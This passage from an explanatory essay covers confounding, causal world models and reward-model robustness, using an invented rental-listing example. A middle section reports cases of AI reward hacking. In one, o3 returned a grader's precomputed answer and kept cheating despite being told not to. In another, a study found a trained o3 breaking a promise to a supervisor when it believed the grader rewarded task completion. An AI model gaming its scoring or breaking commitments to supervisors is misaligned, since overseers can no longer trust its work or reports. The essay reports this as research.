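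The network was trained on systems in which variable D never influenced variable E, then tested on systems in which E depended mainly on a path through D. In the tests, it could act for itself. It ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the ideal strategy better than four simpler rules, two of which used correlations.

In another test, colour, shape and texture were perfectly confounded in the training data. The rewarded object always differed from the others in all three, so networks couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When the features were later varied separately, networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Since the explanation determined what the network learned, a false one would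 presumably have misled it just as effectively. Similarly, an owner's note that a house filled up after a price cut could help a model, but a note crediting the new title could mislead it.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. After seeing four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered, it could find out by experiment that the third feature mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. They write that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", because text includes reports of other people's experiments, but they stress that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. In the five-variable systems, the network had to intervene at test time, which a reward model fitted to a log of titles cannot do.

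Later tests found that larger models were better at some kinds of causal reasoning but not others. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters made it better at inferring from counterfactual statements that one event had not caused another, but no better at inferring that one had. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found that accuracy did not rise steadily with scale, although each new generation of models improved substantially. Training on causal questions also helps. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers about simulated causal systems. The model's accuracy rose with the number of questions and when training moved gradually to larger systems.

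### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that both sides can use. Suppose someone changes an agent's environment, tells the agent what changed and lets it decide again without retraining. If the agent chooses the best action after every change in a large class, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, of everything in the environment that affects its success.

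An agent's choices can reveal a probability, as in this invented example. The agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a house is cheap or luxury, and a share $p$ of the houses are cheap. With probability $q$, which the agent is told, someone replaces the house with a luxury one. The agent should guess "cheap" as long as $(1-q)p > \tfrac12$. If it switches to "luxury" at $q = 0.375$, an observer can work out that $p = 0.8$. The proof uses such switching points, under combinations of changes to all the variables, to work out both the probabilities and how the variables are linked.

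If the agent's choices are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can choose well after any such change.

The theorem covers almost all environments, but under strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the decision must not alter anything else that affects success. Titles break the last assumption because they work by changing what travellers do. A developer could treat the travellers' reaction as part of the scoring rule, but the theorem assumes that the rule is known, and the reaction is what the developer wants to learn. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment.

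*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an agent can optimise its immediate result without learning how its actions change the environment. A model rewarded for one title at a time is closer to that case.

The theorem establishes what a robust agent must have learned, but not that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The two invented rental sites are an example, because their logs are identical but "affordable" helps on one and harms on the other. A capable model might still guess correctly which site it is dealing with, since it has read elsewhere that travellers care about price, but that assumption can't be confirmed from the log.

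### Knowing the cause and following the reward

Even a model that guesses correctly may learn to write "affordable". Under the odds rule, what the model knows about travellers can affect the result only through how often it used the word before training. Suppose a well-informed model initially uses the word in 5% of titles instead of 45%. Training on the apparent gain raises that share to 46% at β = 0.05 and to 98% at β = 0.02.

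Capable models sometimes pursue a score in ways that they themselves describe as unwanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a programming task in which OpenAI's o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own work. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 still cheated 80% of the time when the instructions included "Please do not cheat". MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports many more cases in 2026 that look deliberate.

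*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model respond more to what it believes earns reward. The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader, the process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a task that it could complete by breaking the promise.

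| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as the late version absorbing the documents better, but none explained the results well. They did not use a confounded reward, and nobody appears to have run a similar test with clicks or bookings. But the result makes it plausible that a strong model could write "affordable" even when it has learned that the word doesn't bring in travellers.

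### Capable models as auditors

A developer can make better use of a language model's knowledge before training, to find faults in the data or the reward, for example by asking the model which confounders are missing. Lee (2025), in *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, reports that such agents found unrecognised confounding in medical data and narrowed the confidence intervals. A narrower interval may still be centred on the wrong value, as it was in the example of the invented rental site.

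In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), language models suggested missing confounders for four published studies and computed E-values. An E-value shows how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain away a whole effect. If the outcome is $R$ times as common with the suspected cause as without it, and $R$ is above one, the E-value is

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

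On the rental site, $R$ is 27.6/13.6, or about 2.02, so the E-value is 3.5. A confounder could therefore explain the whole effect if it were associated with both the word and bookings by risk ratios of at least 3.5 each. Price is strong enough, because cheap houses are 4.9 times as common among listings with the word in the title as among those without it, and their booking rate is up to 3.75 times that of luxury houses.

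A language model could easily suggest price, but the developer would still need data to measure price's influence. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models' knowledge of population statistics against large surveys and, based on the results, questions some recent attempts to improve causal inference with such models.

Other tools look for features that a reward model wrongly favours. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers and found six likely biases, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. It then used GPT-4o to add these features to rejected answers, and retrained the reward model on the results to make it more robust. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences without a predefined list of biases and recovered several known ones, such as those involving length and formatting. It searched only the data, so it does not show that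 any particular reward model relies on these features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead asks a language model which qualities should matter, then trains the reward model on pairs that differ in those qualities.

Editing a title can show an auditor that a reward model favours "affordable", but not whether travellers do. Predicting readers' reactions is still difficult even for strong models. Without further training, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the better Upworthy headline less often than a much smaller model trained on experiments. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), from the company Squoosh, reports that a model mostly could not predict the winners of real A/B tests from screenshots of web pages. The model did better than chance on the 49% of tests where its repeated votes mostly agreed, but a stricter follow-up with only 33 predictions did not confirm this.

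### Bounds for an unrecorded confounder

When a confounder is missing from the log, a developer can still calculate how much damage it could do under stated assumptions. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, adapt a bound that Chernozhukov and others developed for causal effects:

$$|\text{estimate}-\text{truth}| \le |\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

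They use it to bound a model's loss on a new kind of text, not the effect of a text. In its original causal form, it can be applied to "affordable" on the invented site:

- σ is the typical error in predicting a booking from the word alone, here 0.39.
- ν is the typical size of the weights, where each listing counts as one divided by the share of listings with its kind of title. Here it is 2.01.
- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in bookings that price would explain, here 3.5%.
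- $C_D^2$ is the proportional increase in the average squared weight when the shares are computed separately for cheap and luxury houses, here 115%.
- ρ is the correlation between the changes that price makes to the predictions and to the weights, and its size is at most 1.

With ρ at its maximum, the error could be as large as 15.9 points. Given the apparent gain of 13.9 points, the true effect could therefore be anywhere from −2 to about 30 points, a range that includes the correct value of −1.

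The log supplies only σ and ν, so the developer has to assume the other three values. If the developer halved the assumed values of $C_Y^2$ and $C_D^2$, the range would run from 6 to 22 points, and the word would wrongly appear safe. The developer can choose plausible values by hiding a recorded variable and measuring its influence, although the missing variable may have a stronger one.

Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case the bound allows. On two real datasets, this initially improved performance on the new kind of text, but assuming that missing variables had very strong effects made performance worse.

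Lin and colleagues also used the bound to compare language models. A variable can be missing because it lies outside the text, or because a model's numerical representation of the text has lost it. A stronger model can reduce the second problem. When the new texts were mathematics problems with altered logic, GPT-4.1 seemed less affected by missing variables than older and simpler models. When the changes were superficial, all the models had similar results, and the researchers suggest that any remaining effect may come from factors outside the text, which do not vary between models.
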